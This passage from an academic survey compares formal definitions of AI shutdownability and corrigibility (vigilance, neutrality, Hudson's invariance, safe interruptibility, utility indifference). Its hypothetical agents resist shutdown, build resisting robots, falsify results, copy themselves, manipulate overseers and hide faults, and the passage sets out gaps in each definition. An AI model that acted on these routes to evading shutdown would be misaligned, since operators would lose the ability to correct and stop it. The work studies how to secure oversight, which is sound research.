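The most serious objection, which Carey and Everitt raise themselves, is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. If designers knew that function, they could build an agent that maximised it, and instructions would be much less useful. Corrigibility is also supposed to protect people when designers have got the utility function wrong, and a method that needs the correct one as an input cannot do that.

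Carey and Everitt reply that the definition gives a precise target for methods that don't require full knowledge of what people value. To help with vigilance, developers could have AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, train the agent to spell out the consequences of what it proposes, or use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to detect lying. To help with caution, they could penalise actions with large or irreversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to miss the target because vigilance with probability one is such a strict requirement, and they leave open how close is close enough.

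The benefit proof allows a partial answer. Suppose that a fraction δ of the situations that arise are ones where the human should ask and doesn't, and that continuing is never more than B units worse than stopping. If the agent is obedient, the same averaging gives

$$E^{\pi}[U] \geq E^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] - \delta B.$$

If stopping is worth 0, lapses happen once in a thousand cases, and the worst lapse loses the human 50 units, then the human loses at most 0.05 units on average. Nayebi proves a similar bound for the assistant's errors, assuming a vigilant overseer. Small lapses are therefore tolerable if the harm they can do is limited. Under non-obstruction, they are not tolerable, because it covers possible people whose losses have no limit.

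To use this bound, a developer needs to estimate δ and B, which requires far less information than specifying a complete utility function. It may be enough to know that deleting a customer database is very bad and that sending a badly worded email is not. But the developer still has to judge when somebody should have asked the agent to stop, and can't determine that from any log of the agent's behavior. A condition that refers only to the agent's own choices would not require this judgement.

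## Not paying to change the chance of shutdown

Many goals give an agent reason to give something up to influence whether it is shut down. Thornley made this precise in 2024 with three theorems. One, described earlier, shows that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will usually prefer either a short trajectory or a long one. Another applies to an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it, where the choice affects only the probability of a press. Under six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and has no objection to tampering in itself, it tries to prevent a press whenever it prefers to keep running and tries to cause one whenever it prefers to be off.

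The remaining theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to influence shutdown. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second timestep than 50 in the first, so it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. Suppose also that it doesn't care about adding a final timestep with no discoveries, so ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ is exactly as good to it as ⟨50, shutdown⟩. Then it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it will give up 50 facts in the first timestep to avoid an early shutdown. A more patient agent would give up more. Developers could train an agent to be impatient, but it would then neglect work with delayed benefits.

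Thorstad objects that nobody in this model asks the agent to stop. A dog on a walk may prefer to eat something disgusting, yet drop it when its owner asks. Similarly, an agent that receives a shutdown request learns that carrying on may do harm, and if it respects people's wishes, it will not want to tamper with the button once they have asked it to stop. The objection seems right for agents that already care what people want. Thornley wants protection in case training fails to produce such an agent, so the usual example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

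Thornley's remedy is neutrality, which requires that the agent never give anything up to shift probability between trajectory-lengths. Unlike vigilance and caution, neutrality is defined without referring to what is good for people.

### The exact condition

As before, an agent prefers an option if it chooses it every time, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. It is indifferent if it lacks a preference and the slightest improvement to either option would make it choose that option every time. An agent *weakly prefers* X to Y if it either prefers X to Y or is indifferent between them.

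Two lotteries are *same-length* if they give some chance to the same trajectory-lengths, even if the sizes of those chances differ. For example, if resisting shutdown gives an agent a 1% chance of stopping early and a 99% chance of stopping late, and allowing shutdown reverses those numbers, the two lotteries are same-length. The definition matters because Thornley wants to train agents to choose at random between trajectories of different lengths, and an agent that treated resisting or allowing shutdown as such a choice would sometimes resist.

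Thornley argues that a competent agent never faces such a choice in real use. To face one, it would have to be certain that one of its actions rules out some trajectory-length. If it updates its beliefs in the standard way, it would then keep the probability of that length at zero whatever evidence arrived later. It might even accept a bet in which it loses everything if that length comes up and gains nothing if it doesn't.

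Let $X_l$ be what lottery X offers on the supposition that the trajectory has length $l$. An agent is neutral if it always chooses X over Y whenever

1. X and Y are same-length,
2. for every length $l$ that has some chance, the agent weakly prefers $X_l$ to $Y_l$, and
3. for at least one such length, it prefers $X_l$ to $Y_l$.

How likely each length is makes no difference, as long as it is possible.

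In Thornley's main example, the paperclip agent recognises that people want to shut it down. It can allow this or put effort into resisting. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip in the first timestep but makes a second timestep much more likely.

| | If it runs for one timestep | If it runs for two timesteps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
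| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist, because resisting gives an expected 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 paperclips, while allowing shutdown gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip whether it runs for one timestep or two. Resisting raises the average only by making the longer trajectory more likely, and a neutral agent won't give up paperclips to do that.

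### From random choice to never resisting

Thornley's argument that these agents do not resist shutdown goes as follows.

1. The agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length.
2. If an agent has no preference among some options, it will not pay to shift probability from one to another.
3. So the agent is neutral.
4. Resisting shutdown is costly. For every way the agent could resist, there is a same-length way of allowing shutdown that the agent weakly prefers at every length and prefers at one.
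5. So the agent never resists shutdown.

Developers would train the agent to satisfy Premise 1 by giving it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same trajectory-length. This teaches the agent to vary its choice, and Thornley and colleagues report that it works in simple agents. Thornley extends the result from trajectories to lotteries by assuming that an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. Under this assumption, an agent with no preference between any short trajectory and any long one also has no preference between a lottery over short trajectories and a lottery over long ones.

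To support premise 2, Thornley imagines a shop that gives away ice cream and spins a wheel to pick the flavor. A customer with no preference among the flavors would not pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley also expects ordinary training to teach agents not to pay in such cases. An agent sent for coffee may choose at random between two identical cups, and its user won't mind. But bribing the barista to make the right-hand cup more likely wastes the user's money, so training will discourage it.

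The argument is weaker for trajectory-lengths than for coffee cups. The agent picks either cup because its user doesn't care which one it brings. It varies trajectory-lengths because training rewarded variety, and it might still be willing to give something up for a longer run. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth uses "no preference" to mean that an agent would not give up anything to swap one option for the other. That makes Premise 2 close to true by definition, but random choice no longer shows that the agent lacks a preference. Thornley replies in the comments that choosing randomly and being unwilling to give anything up to swap go together in people and probably will in artificial agents, but calls this a hypothesis. Experimenters could test it by letting an agent that picks lengths at random give something up for a longer one.

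If both premises hold, neutrality follows. The agent has no preference among the outcomes of X at different lengths, and choosing Y instead would mean accepting something worse to change their probabilities. The last step of the argument also requires that an agent never pick an option when it prefers another available one. Most of the doubt about the conclusion therefore concerns premise 4.

### Is resisting always costly?

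Resisting shutdown takes time, energy or computing power. Thornley thinks the agent could almost always have used these for its goal instead, though there are exceptions.

Suppose the paperclip agent builds a factory in the most convenient place, which is on top of the only shutdown button. It has wasted nothing, because no option that leaves the button clear would be better for it. Thornley replies that the agent has blocked the button by accident and would have left a button elsewhere alone, so people only need several separate ways of stopping it. That seems a good answer for factories, but it is weaker when one convenient action blocks many of those ways at once. For example, an agent that runs a company's network might tighten the access rules to keep intruders out and, in doing so, lock its operators out of every off switch.

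A commenter on Wentworth's post describes a case that is harder to classify. A money-making agent persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to people who run money-making AIs, including its owner. The stipend provides the income the owner wanted, but it also gives the owner a reason never to switch the agent off. A neutral agent would seek the stipend for the income alone, so neutrality does not protect the owner from this influence.

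The agent may also build other agents, simply because more agents can make more paperclips. Thornley points out that the agent's easiest way to do this is to copy itself, and that the copies would be neutral too. But if the agent can rent another company's model, that may be even easier, and the company may not have trained its model to be neutral.

Another exception arises when an agent treats its own survival as evidence. In a variant of the main example, surviving after resisting shutdown would show the agent that it is powerful enough to make ten paperclips in the second timestep. Resisting then gives 0 paperclips at the shorter length and 10 at the longer one, while allowing shutdown gives 1 and 3. Neither option is better at both lengths, so neutrality doesn't determine which one the agent chooses.

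Thornley expects such cases to matter little. Surviving without resisting is also good news for the agent, since it suggests that people are content to let it work. Surviving after weak resistance would be stronger evidence of the agent's power than surviving after strong resistance, so the agent would rather resist weakly. In Thornley's numbers, weak resistance raises the chance of survival only from 10% to 10.01%. But a very capable agent might succeed with hardly any effort, and then its preference for weak resistance would not protect anyone. Thornley also argues that this kind of evidence matters less as the agent learns how powerful it is, which seems more reassuring.

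Resistance that an agent arranges in advance is more troubling, because neutrality can require it. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user is about to learn whether its final job will pay nothing or $3. If the job pays $3, people will probably shut the agent down before it can do the job. The agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown for it only if the job pays $3. If shutdown comes early, the agent earns $2 with or without the robot. If shutdown comes late, it earns $2.50 on average without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot means that a larger share of the cases with late shutdown include the $3 job. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if doing so is free.

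Wentworth describes a case in which the overall chance of shutdown is unchanged but people no longer decide when the agent stops. The agent arranges for people to press the button in some situations where the agent would achieve little by continuing, and prevents an equal number of presses in situations where it would achieve more. Thornley replies that an agent can do this only if it can bind itself beforehand, because a neutral agent won't give anything up to resist shutdown once it learns which situation it is in. Binding itself will normally require the agent to give something up, and the way that requires giving up the least is likely to be one that people can see.

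Finally, resisting shutdown may sometimes carry no disadvantage for the agent. For example, an agent setting up a server may have to choose between "stop on request" and "keep running" on a form, where ticking either box takes the same effort. If the choice makes no difference to what the agent achieves for each length of time it might run, neutrality doesn't favor either box, and the agent may pick at random. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a different design that also deters interference by making it disadvantageous, and notes that people must therefore make disrupting the shutdown channel at least slightly disadvantageous to the agent. Thornley suggests doing this deliberately, for instance by training in some aversion to resistance or by pledging not to trade with agents that resist. These precautions are sensible, but they make a neutral agent's safety depend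 on its surroundings as well as its preferences.

### Whose costs count

In Thornley's theorem, a cost is anything the agent would rather avoid when trajectory-length is held fixed. Spending money or computing power counts as a cost only if the agent would rather keep them. So if an agent spends $100 to delay its shutdown, a tester can't yet conclude that the agent lacks neutrality. It may not care about the $100, or it may value acts of resistance for their own sake. Thornley has to rule out the second preference separately, because a neutral agent with this preference could still resist.

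The tester would first have to elicit the agent's preferences. They could fix the shutdown time, convince the agent that it is fixed, and repeatedly offer it a choice between keeping and losing $100. If the agent always keeps the money, then losing it is a cost at that trajectory-length. The tester would need to repeat this for the other lengths and check that paying for a delay doesn't also buy the agent something else it wants. This is easy enough for a program that collects coins in a grid, but much harder for an agent built on a language model, which may pursue somewhat different aims in different tasks.

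The alternative is to count money, time and computing power as costs whether or not the agent cares about them. The condition would then be that the agent never spends any of these to change its chance of shutdown. Auditors could check much of this from bills and logs, and this reading fits how Wentworth describes preference in terms of spending resources. On either reading, an agent with no separate reason to report a broken off switch would not spend even a moment doing so.

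But neither the resource condition nor the theorem's condition implies the other. An agent that doesn't mind using computing power could spend a million dollars' worth on resistance and still be neutral in Thornley's sense. Conversely, an agent could spend nothing and fail to be neutral. Suppose a research agent would rather report accurate results, however long it runs, but falsifies one to please the person deciding whether to shut it down. It has given up accuracy to try to run longer, without spending any extra resources.

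In an earlier post, Thornley avoids the problem in training by designing tasks where any time or computation the agent spends on influencing its shutdown also reduces what it can achieve. A log of the resources used is then a fair guide to what the agent gives up, in the sense the theorem requires. For an agent in ordinary use, a developer who wants to rely on the theorem must give some evidence that the agent values what it would have to spend.

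### The price in performance

Neutrality doesn't settle many of the choices a useful agent has to make. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later, with a 1% chance that people shut it down in between. The first option is better if they do and the second is better if they don't, so neutrality doesn't apply. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *neutrality+*. For same-length lotteries X and Y with finitely many possible lengths, the agent always chooses X over Y if

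$$\sum_l u_l(X_l) > \sum_l u_l(Y_l),$$

where $u_l$ is the agent's utility function for trajectories of length $l$. An expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length. A neutral+ agent ignores those probabilities. If its utility is the number of dollars earned, waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2, so it waits.

The proof relies on a common scale for the different lengths. Developers can set one by training the agent to be indifferent between an extra dollar on a short run and an extra dollar on a long run when the two are equally likely. The same example shows how the proof works:

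1. Waiting offers $0 on the short run and $3 on the long one. By neutrality, the agent prefers this to an even gamble between the two lengths that offers $0 and $2.80.
2. By the common scale, that gamble is exactly as good as an even gamble that offers $1.40 at either length.
3. By neutrality again, the agent prefers $1.40 at either length to taking the dollar now, which offers $1 at either length.
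4. So, if its preferences are transitive, it prefers waiting to taking the dollar now.

Thornley compares a neutral+ agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save for later and take care to avoid injury. Similarly, a neutral robot can wait for a gap in the traffic before crossing a road. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so a crash doesn't count as shutdown.

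However, neutrality+ also settles some of the earlier exceptions, not always in people's favor. If a paperclip counts the same at either length, then in the case where survival is evidence of power, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, strong resistance scores 0 + 10 = 10, and Thornley's feeble resistance scores 0 + 11 = 11. The agent will therefore always resist feebly, whereas neutrality alone did not determine what it would do. It will also build the robot at any price below about 42 cents, though not at the $1 that Thornley considers.

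Thorstad's main complaint is that this approach carries a high safety tax, meaning it sacrifices performance for safety. Thorstad compares the agent to a tax-dodger who reasons, "If I go to jail, I'll be better off not having paid, and if I don't go to jail, I'll also be better off not having paid." The tax-dodger ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. In Thorstad's example, an agent has two timesteps to collect coins and can press a button to get three more timesteps. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, but an agent trained to choose between lengths at random presses it only some of the time. The loss can be as large as you like, depending on how many coins the agent could reach with the extra time.

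Thornley discusses a similar analogy and replies that the agent isn't making a mistake. The tax-dodger would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail, whereas the agent has no preference between a long trajectory and a short one. This defends the agent's reasoning but doesn't answer Thorstad, because the user does prefer the longer trajectory with more coins.

One of Thornley's own examples shows how large the loss can be. An agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance that people then shut it down, or steal $2, with a 99% chance that they do. If it isn't shut down, it earns another $100. Honest work earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns more both if it is shut down ($2 rather than $1) and if it isn't ($102 rather than $101).

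Thornley's earlier post argues that any shutdownable agent must be reckless in this way. Suppose the agent can instead earn $1 and disable its shutdown button, or earn $2 and ignore the button, with the same chances of shutdown as before. If it cares only about the money and when it arrives, it has to treat the two cases alike, so it either steals in the first or disables the button in the second. Developers can avoid this only by giving the agent other preferences, such as an aversion to theft. A neutral agent works honestly if stealing is worth nothing to it in the first timestep. Since the agent doesn't resist shutdown, developers who notice that such a preference is missing can stop the agent and train it in.

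This is a good reply in the case of theft, but the tax remains, and its size depends on the job. An agent that answers customers' emails loses little by ignoring its chance of shutdown. But an agent that monitors hospital patients overnight should warn the staff if a scheduled restart would leave nobody watching. A neutral agent will not make that effort merely to stay on, so its developers would have to train it to value the warning itself.

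Hudson raises a different problem, which is most serious after people have told the agent to stop. According to Hudson, Thornley's agents treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Suppose the agent has received the command and has time for one more action. It can tidy up its work, which is worth 1 unit, or start a project that will be worth 3 units if the agent is still running in the next timestep, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Apart from the probabilities, this is the choice between $1 now and $3 later, so a neutral+ agent starts the project, even though tidying up is worth over 300,000 times as much on average.

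Thornley notes that developers can weight trajectory-lengths so that the agent acts as if some were less likely than others. But they have to choose these weights in advance. If they want the agent to make long-term investments, the weights must make it act as if it will probably keep running, and it will still act that way after a command that almost certainly ends its run. Developers could also train it to place no value on anything it achieves after a stop command, which would remove its reason to start the project. But they would have to instil this additional preference, and it would help only if the agent recognised the command.

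## Acting as if shutdown made no difference

A neutral+ agent ignores how likely each trajectory-length is, so it acts as if it had no influence over when it stops. Other definitions use this idea more directly by comparing what an agent does with a reference case. Hudson's is a world where attempts to change the agent have no effect, and Nayebi's is what would happen if the agent did nothing.

### Goals that would survive anyway

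Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of goal update, a change to what the agent pursues. People send these updates through designated channels, such as a particular signal. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions for achieving it never change when the goal is guaranteed to survive these updates.

To make this exact, let P give the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. Let $P_C$ be the same, except that in a chosen set C of states, updates through designated channels leave the agent's goal as it was. Write $A^*_G(s; P)$ for the actions that an optimal policy for goal G might take in state s. Then G is corrigible if

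$$A^*_G(s; P) = A^*_G(s; P_C)$$

for every state s in which the agent has goal G, and for every choice of C.

Suppose an agent earns 10 units for reaching a target. The direct route has a 50% chance of triggering a shutdown, but the agent can give up 1 unit to take a detour to a button that blocks the shutdown signal. The detour is the better choice because it earns 9 units, while the direct route earns 5 on average. If shutdown had no effect, the direct route would be better because it would earn 10 units and the detour would still earn 9. The goal is not corrigible because the best action depends on whether shutdown has an effect.

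The definition considers every choice of C because comparing only the cases where updates work everywhere and nowhere can miss an incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose there is no button, but there are two routes, worth 10 and 9, each with a 50% chance of shutdown. The agent takes the first route if updates work everywhere (5 against 4.5) and also if they work nowhere (10 against 9). But if updates failed only on the second route, the agent would take that one (9 against 5) because people couldn't stop it there.

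However, the definition only requires the best actions to stay the same, not to be good. Suppose a goal rewards the agent for refusing updates and ignores everything after the current step. Refusing is best whether or not the goal would have survived, so this goal is formally corrigible. A goal that makes accepting and refusing equally good is also corrigible under the definition, although an agent with that goal might refuse every request. Hudson's method for constructing corrigible goals avoids both problems by adding a small bonus for accepting, but the definition doesn't require this bonus.

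Hudson calls a corrigible goal *interruptible* if the possibility that an update will cut an action short also never changes which actions are best. Hudson proves that if the agent has a rich enough set of actions, only a goal that scores each action before its results are known can be interruptible. If the score depends on the results, the agent has a reason to favor actions that people are less likely to cut short.

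### From goals to policies

A developer who has trained a language model has a policy, but may not know of any goal for which that policy is optimal. Replacing the goal with the policy in Hudson's definition would let every policy pass, including one that always disables the off switch. A policy is a fixed rule, so replacing P with $P_C$ without the agent noticing doesn't change what it does in a given state. Optimal policies can fail the test only because an optimal policy for P may differ from an optimal policy for $P_C$.

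To get a useful test, one has to let the agent observe the difference. Let x be everything the agent has observed, and let $x_C$ be the same with convincing evidence that updates will have no effect. One could then require that, for every such pair and every action a,

$$|\pi(a \mid x) - \pi(a \mid x_C)| \leq \varepsilon.$$

The definition includes a tolerance ε because language models choose partly at random. Suppose a coding agent copies itself to another server in 4% of runs when it learns that its developers plan to replace it tomorrow, but in only 0.1% of runs when it also learns that the replacement will fail. If ε is 1%, the agent fails the test, because the two rates differ by 3.9 percentage points.

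Unlike Hudson's version, this one needs pairs of situations that differ only in whether updates work, and these are hard to construct. For example, if the developers tell the coding agent that they have cancelled its replacement, it also learns that they may be satisfied with its work, which could change its behavior for reasons unrelated to avoiding replacement.

The other weakness is that a policy that always disables the switch still passes. An optimal agent would not normally do this, because it gains nothing by spending effort to block an update that would have no effect. Ruling this out for arbitrary policies takes a separate requirement that an agent must not spend effort blocking updates it believes cannot work. This again raises the question of whose costs count.

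### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines a similar property for agents that are still learning. In its example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or, for a larger reward, fetch boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to switch it off and carry it in. As a result, the robot may learn to stay inside, which nobody intended.

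They model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. If h is everything that has happened so far, the agent's behavior is

$$\mathrm{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid h) + (1-\theta_t I(h))\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

With probability $\theta_t I(h)$, the agent follows the interruption policy $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$, which might be to stand still. Otherwise it follows its own policy $\pi$. The function $I$ indicates when an interruption is called for, and $\theta_t$ limits how often interruptions happen so that the agent can still explore.

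The policy π is safely interruptible if, for any I and any interruption policy, $\theta_t$ can rise towards 1 in such a way that

$$V^{*}_t - V^{\pi}_t \to 0.$$

Here $V^*_t$ is the value of following the best policy from time t if no more interruptions come, and $V^\pi_t$ is the value of following π under the same assumption. Both values are measured from the situation the interrupted agent has actually reached. So however often people have interrupted the agent, it should eventually act as well as it would if they were never going to interrupt it again.

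Orseau and Armstrong give an example of an agent that fails. Reward at each step counts half as much as reward at the step before. The agent can stay where it is and get 0.9 per step, or move to a place where it can get 1 per step but people interrupt it at least half the time. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 and staying is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With interruptions, moving is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account stays, so nobody interrupts it again. Its record would look perfect, as would that of the chatbot that charms its users out of asking it to stop.

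Whether an agent learns to act as if shutdown made no difference depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will next take the best action it knows, so an interruption doesn't lower the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it, so the agent learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

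*New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts safe interruptibility with utility indifference. Safe interruptibility concerns people overriding an agent's everyday actions, while utility indifference concerns people changing its goals.

Safe interruptibility applies to policies, but determining which policy is best still requires a reward function. The definition also describes only the long run, so it allows an agent to avoid interruptions while it is learning. Finally, it assumes that interruptions work, because the model treats the mechanism that makes the agent follow the interruption policy as part of the agent. The definition therefore covers only what the agent learns from being stopped.

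Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, which they suggest may need a completely different solution. Suppose people switch an agent off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. They would like it to leave its work in good order beforehand, but an agent that acts as if no interruption will come may start a delicate four-hour job at 1 a.m.

### Who looks after the switch?

The scheduled shutdown illustrates a general problem. An agent that acts exactly as it would if shutdown were impossible usually makes no effort to prepare for shutdown. It has no reason to test its off switch, replace the switch's battery or make sure that its subagents can be stopped.

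Utility indifference has this problem, as the building-site example showed, because the agent plans as if nobody will press the button.

Planning this way can also give an agent a reason to press the button itself. Suppose an agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. Soares and colleagues show that a utility-indifferent agent would rather build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent considers only the cases in which nobody presses the button. Once it has built the arm, the coin lands heads in all of those cases, so the agent expects 10.

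The mistake is to condition on the button not being pressed. If the agent instead supposed that an intervention kept the button up, it would expect 5 with or without the arm, because the intervention is no evidence about the coin. An invariance condition should therefore compare the agent's behavior with its behavior under an intervention. Hudson's definition does something similar, because $P_C$ changes the effect of an update but keeps the cases in which one arrives.

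Hudson deals with subagents separately. A goal is *recursively corrigible* if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. Applying this definition requires knowing which actions create agents without such goals. Hudson assumes a list of these actions and suggests that, in the short term, it could consist of those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Such a list would omit the action of delegating work to an incorrigible model that somebody else has already trained.

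### Planning for a request

Causal indifference, the variant introduced earlier, does make an agent prepare for shutdown. In Carey and Everitt's version, the agent picks the policy that maximises

$$E^{\pi}[U_N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + E^{\pi}[U_S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)].$$

The first term scores the task, and the second scores shutting down, where $U_S$ is 0 if the agent and its subagents stop and −k if they don't. Neither term includes the agent's influence over the shutdown request, so the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a request.

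If k is 1,000 in the building site example, machinery that ignores shutdown commands scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, and machinery that obeys them scores 9.99 + 0 = 9.99. The agent therefore builds the obedient machinery, even if the real chance of a shutdown request is one in a million.

The size of k also determines how much effort the agent puts into preparing. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent should not put preserving its shutdown behavior above everything else, because it might then waste resources repeatedly checking that it could stop. With k at 1,000, an agent would give up at most 1 unit of task utility for a check that cut the chance of a failed shutdown from 1% to 0.9%.

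Whether the agent keeps the switch working depends on what H stands for. If H=0 means that a person has asked for shutdown, the agent has to make sure that the request gets through, because a broken wire would leave the agent running. If H=0 means that the button is down, the agent has no reason to free a jammed button that nobody can push, because in the supposed case the button is already down.

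Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) describes the idea by imagining a hidden mechanism that very occasionally holds the shutdown button up and, equally rarely, pushes it down by itself. The agent cares only about these rare cases, in which pushing or guarding the button makes no difference.

Taylor's two problems arise because cases where the button fails are so unlike normal life. The agent will accept bad bets, such as one that pays $100 if someone pushes the button and it fails, and costs $10 otherwise. If the agent thinks that people will push the button half the time, it expects to gain $45 on average in the cases where the button fails. But the button almost always works, so the agent almost always loses $10.

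The more serious problem is that in some of these cases, people have tried to stop the agent and failed, and they may then turn to other means, such as bombs. Although the agent is indifferent to the button, its goal is still to do its task well in these cases, so it has an incentive to prevent other ways of stopping it. It could do this by manipulating people beforehand so that they won't resist if the button fails.

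Hudson's definition has a similar gap, partly on purpose, because it covers only designated channels. In one of Hudson's experiments, the agent is meant to accept one shutdown signal and disable another that comes through an undesignated channel. This makes sense if the second signal comes from a stranger. But if the designated channel fails and the operators have to cut the power, the definition covers this only if someone has designated that route too. The list of channels should therefore include every emergency stop that authorised people might need.

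### Leaving the switch alone

Another approach is to restrict how the agent may affect the means of shutdown. This is better than forbidding it to affect the chance of a shutdown request, since good conduct also affects that chance. Soares and colleagues note that an agent might take extra care to make a subagent stoppable, which might reassure its programmers and make them less likely to press the button.

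In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi requires that no move the agent makes disables, hides or presses the off switch. Nor may any move raise the expected loss of control above what it would be if the agent did nothing:

$$E[L_{t+1} \mid \text{move}] \leq E[L_{t+1} \mid \text{do nothing}].$$

L runs from 0, when people have full control, to 1, when they have none. Each action adds to L an amount that the designer has set according to the action's risk, plus random noise. Every subagent the agent creates must meet the same condition, and so must any that those subagents create. This rules out the unstoppable machinery on the building site, because the software that controls it would be a subagent.

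The rule is very strict if doing nothing is perfectly safe. Any action that adds even 0.001 to the meter then breaks the rule, however useful the action is, unless the meter is already close to 1. A designer would have to give most everyday actions a risk of exactly zero.

### A switch that wears out

The rule is too lenient if doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose the off switch runs on a battery, and each day that nobody charges it adds 0.1 to the expected loss of control. An agent that spends the day on its task without charging the battery follows the rule, because doing nothing would also have added 0.1. If the agent does this every day, after ten days nobody will be able to shut it down.

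This can't happen in Nayebi's simpler one-round model, where doing nothing leaves the world unchanged by definition. In that model, the agent loses points for any change in the probability that the switch works, even an improvement. It loses 0.4 points for raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the same as for lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5. Soares and colleagues, however, want agents to repair broken switches. The later rule permits repairs but doesn't require them.

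One could choose a different baseline. Suppose a technician used to charge the battery but stopped when the agent took over the building's maintenance. Compare this with a case where a storm damages the switch and the agent could do nothing about it.

| Baseline | Agent lets the battery run down | Storm damages the switch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing that day | passes | passes |
| The switch stays as it was the day before | fails | fails |
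| Nobody ever deployed the agent | fails | passes |

The last baseline seems to give the right answer in both cases, but it is the hardest to apply because it requires knowing what people would have done without the agent. If the technician was about to retire and nobody would have taken over the job, the agent may again let the battery die.

Obedience, which needs no baseline, requires that a request made on any given day would stop the agent. The agent is therefore not obedient once the switch stops working, whether the cause is the battery or the storm. Operators need to know whether a request would stop the agent when they decide if it is safe to keep it running. The baseline helps them decide whether to retrain the agent or just repair the switch.

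## Where the definitions disagree

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices and discovers one morning that it has been misreading some foreign bank codes and sending money to the wrong accounts. Reporting the fault to its manager would take as long as paying one invoice. If it reports the fault, there is a 95% chance that the manager will shut it down that morning, after it has paid nine invoices. If it doesn't report the fault, it will have paid ten by then, and there is a 98% chance that it will work all day and pay a hundred.

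Most people would want the agent to report the fault, but the main definitions of shutdownability differ on whether it should. The papers that propose them don't discuss this agent, so we have to work out what each definition implies about it.

### An agent that finds its own fault

Obedience doesn't settle the matter, because an agent that would stop on request passes whether or not it reports the fault.

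Shutdown instructability can require a faulty agent to report its fault, because the agent has to ensure that its manager is vigilant. Suppose a day's work is worth 1 unit to the company if the agent is sound and −5 if it is faulty, and stopping the agent is worth 0. If a quarter of such agents are faulty and none of them reports it, letting one continue is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−5) = −0.5 on average. A manager who can't tell which agents are faulty ought to ask for shutdown, and if the manager doesn't ask, the agent has failed to ensure vigilance. But if at most one agent in six is faulty, continuing is on average no worse than stopping, and an agent that doesn't report its fault still meets the definition. A faulty agent can also meet it without reporting anything if it repairs itself or stops unasked, because letting it continue then does no harm.

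If the agent cares only about how many invoices it pays, neutrality requires it not to report. By reporting, it would pay nine invoices instead of ten if it stops that morning, and 99 instead of 100 if it runs all day. In both cases it would give up an invoice only to make an early shutdown more likely. Thornley notes that neutral agents won't accept such a loss either to seek or to avoid shutdown.

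Developers could address this by making the agent care about honesty. Neutrality allows almost any preferences among trajectories of the same length, so Thornley's remedy for the agent that steals should work here too. If the agent values reporting a known fault as much as paying three invoices, reporting is worth 9 + 3 = 12 on the short run and 99 + 3 = 102 on the long run, compared with 10 and 100 for silence. Neutrality then requires the agent to report the fault.

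A neutral agent needs only a weak preference for honesty, which strengthens this reply. An agent that maximised the expected number of invoices would expect 98.2 if it kept quiet and 13.5 if it reported, so it would have to value honesty at about 85 invoices to report. A neutral agent would report if it valued honesty at slightly more than one invoice. But it still needs that preference, and neutrality is meant for agents whose other training has failed, which may not care about honesty at all.

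Under the invariance condition, an agent that keeps quiet about a fault passes if it would also keep quiet when shutdown had no effect. The agent that maximises expected invoices fails if it is given the same mild preference for honesty, worth three invoices. If it knew that nobody could shut it down, it would report the fault, because reporting would be worth 102 invoices to it and keeping quiet would be worth 100. It keeps quiet only because shutdown is possible. Invariance therefore rules out hiding a fault in order to keep running, but allows an agent that never reports faults to anyone.

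### May an agent cause its own shutdown?

A strict ban on interference would forbid the agent from reporting the fault, because reporting it raises the chance of a shutdown request from 2% to 95%. Under such a ban, an agent must not touch its off switch or make a shutdown request more or less likely than if it did nothing.

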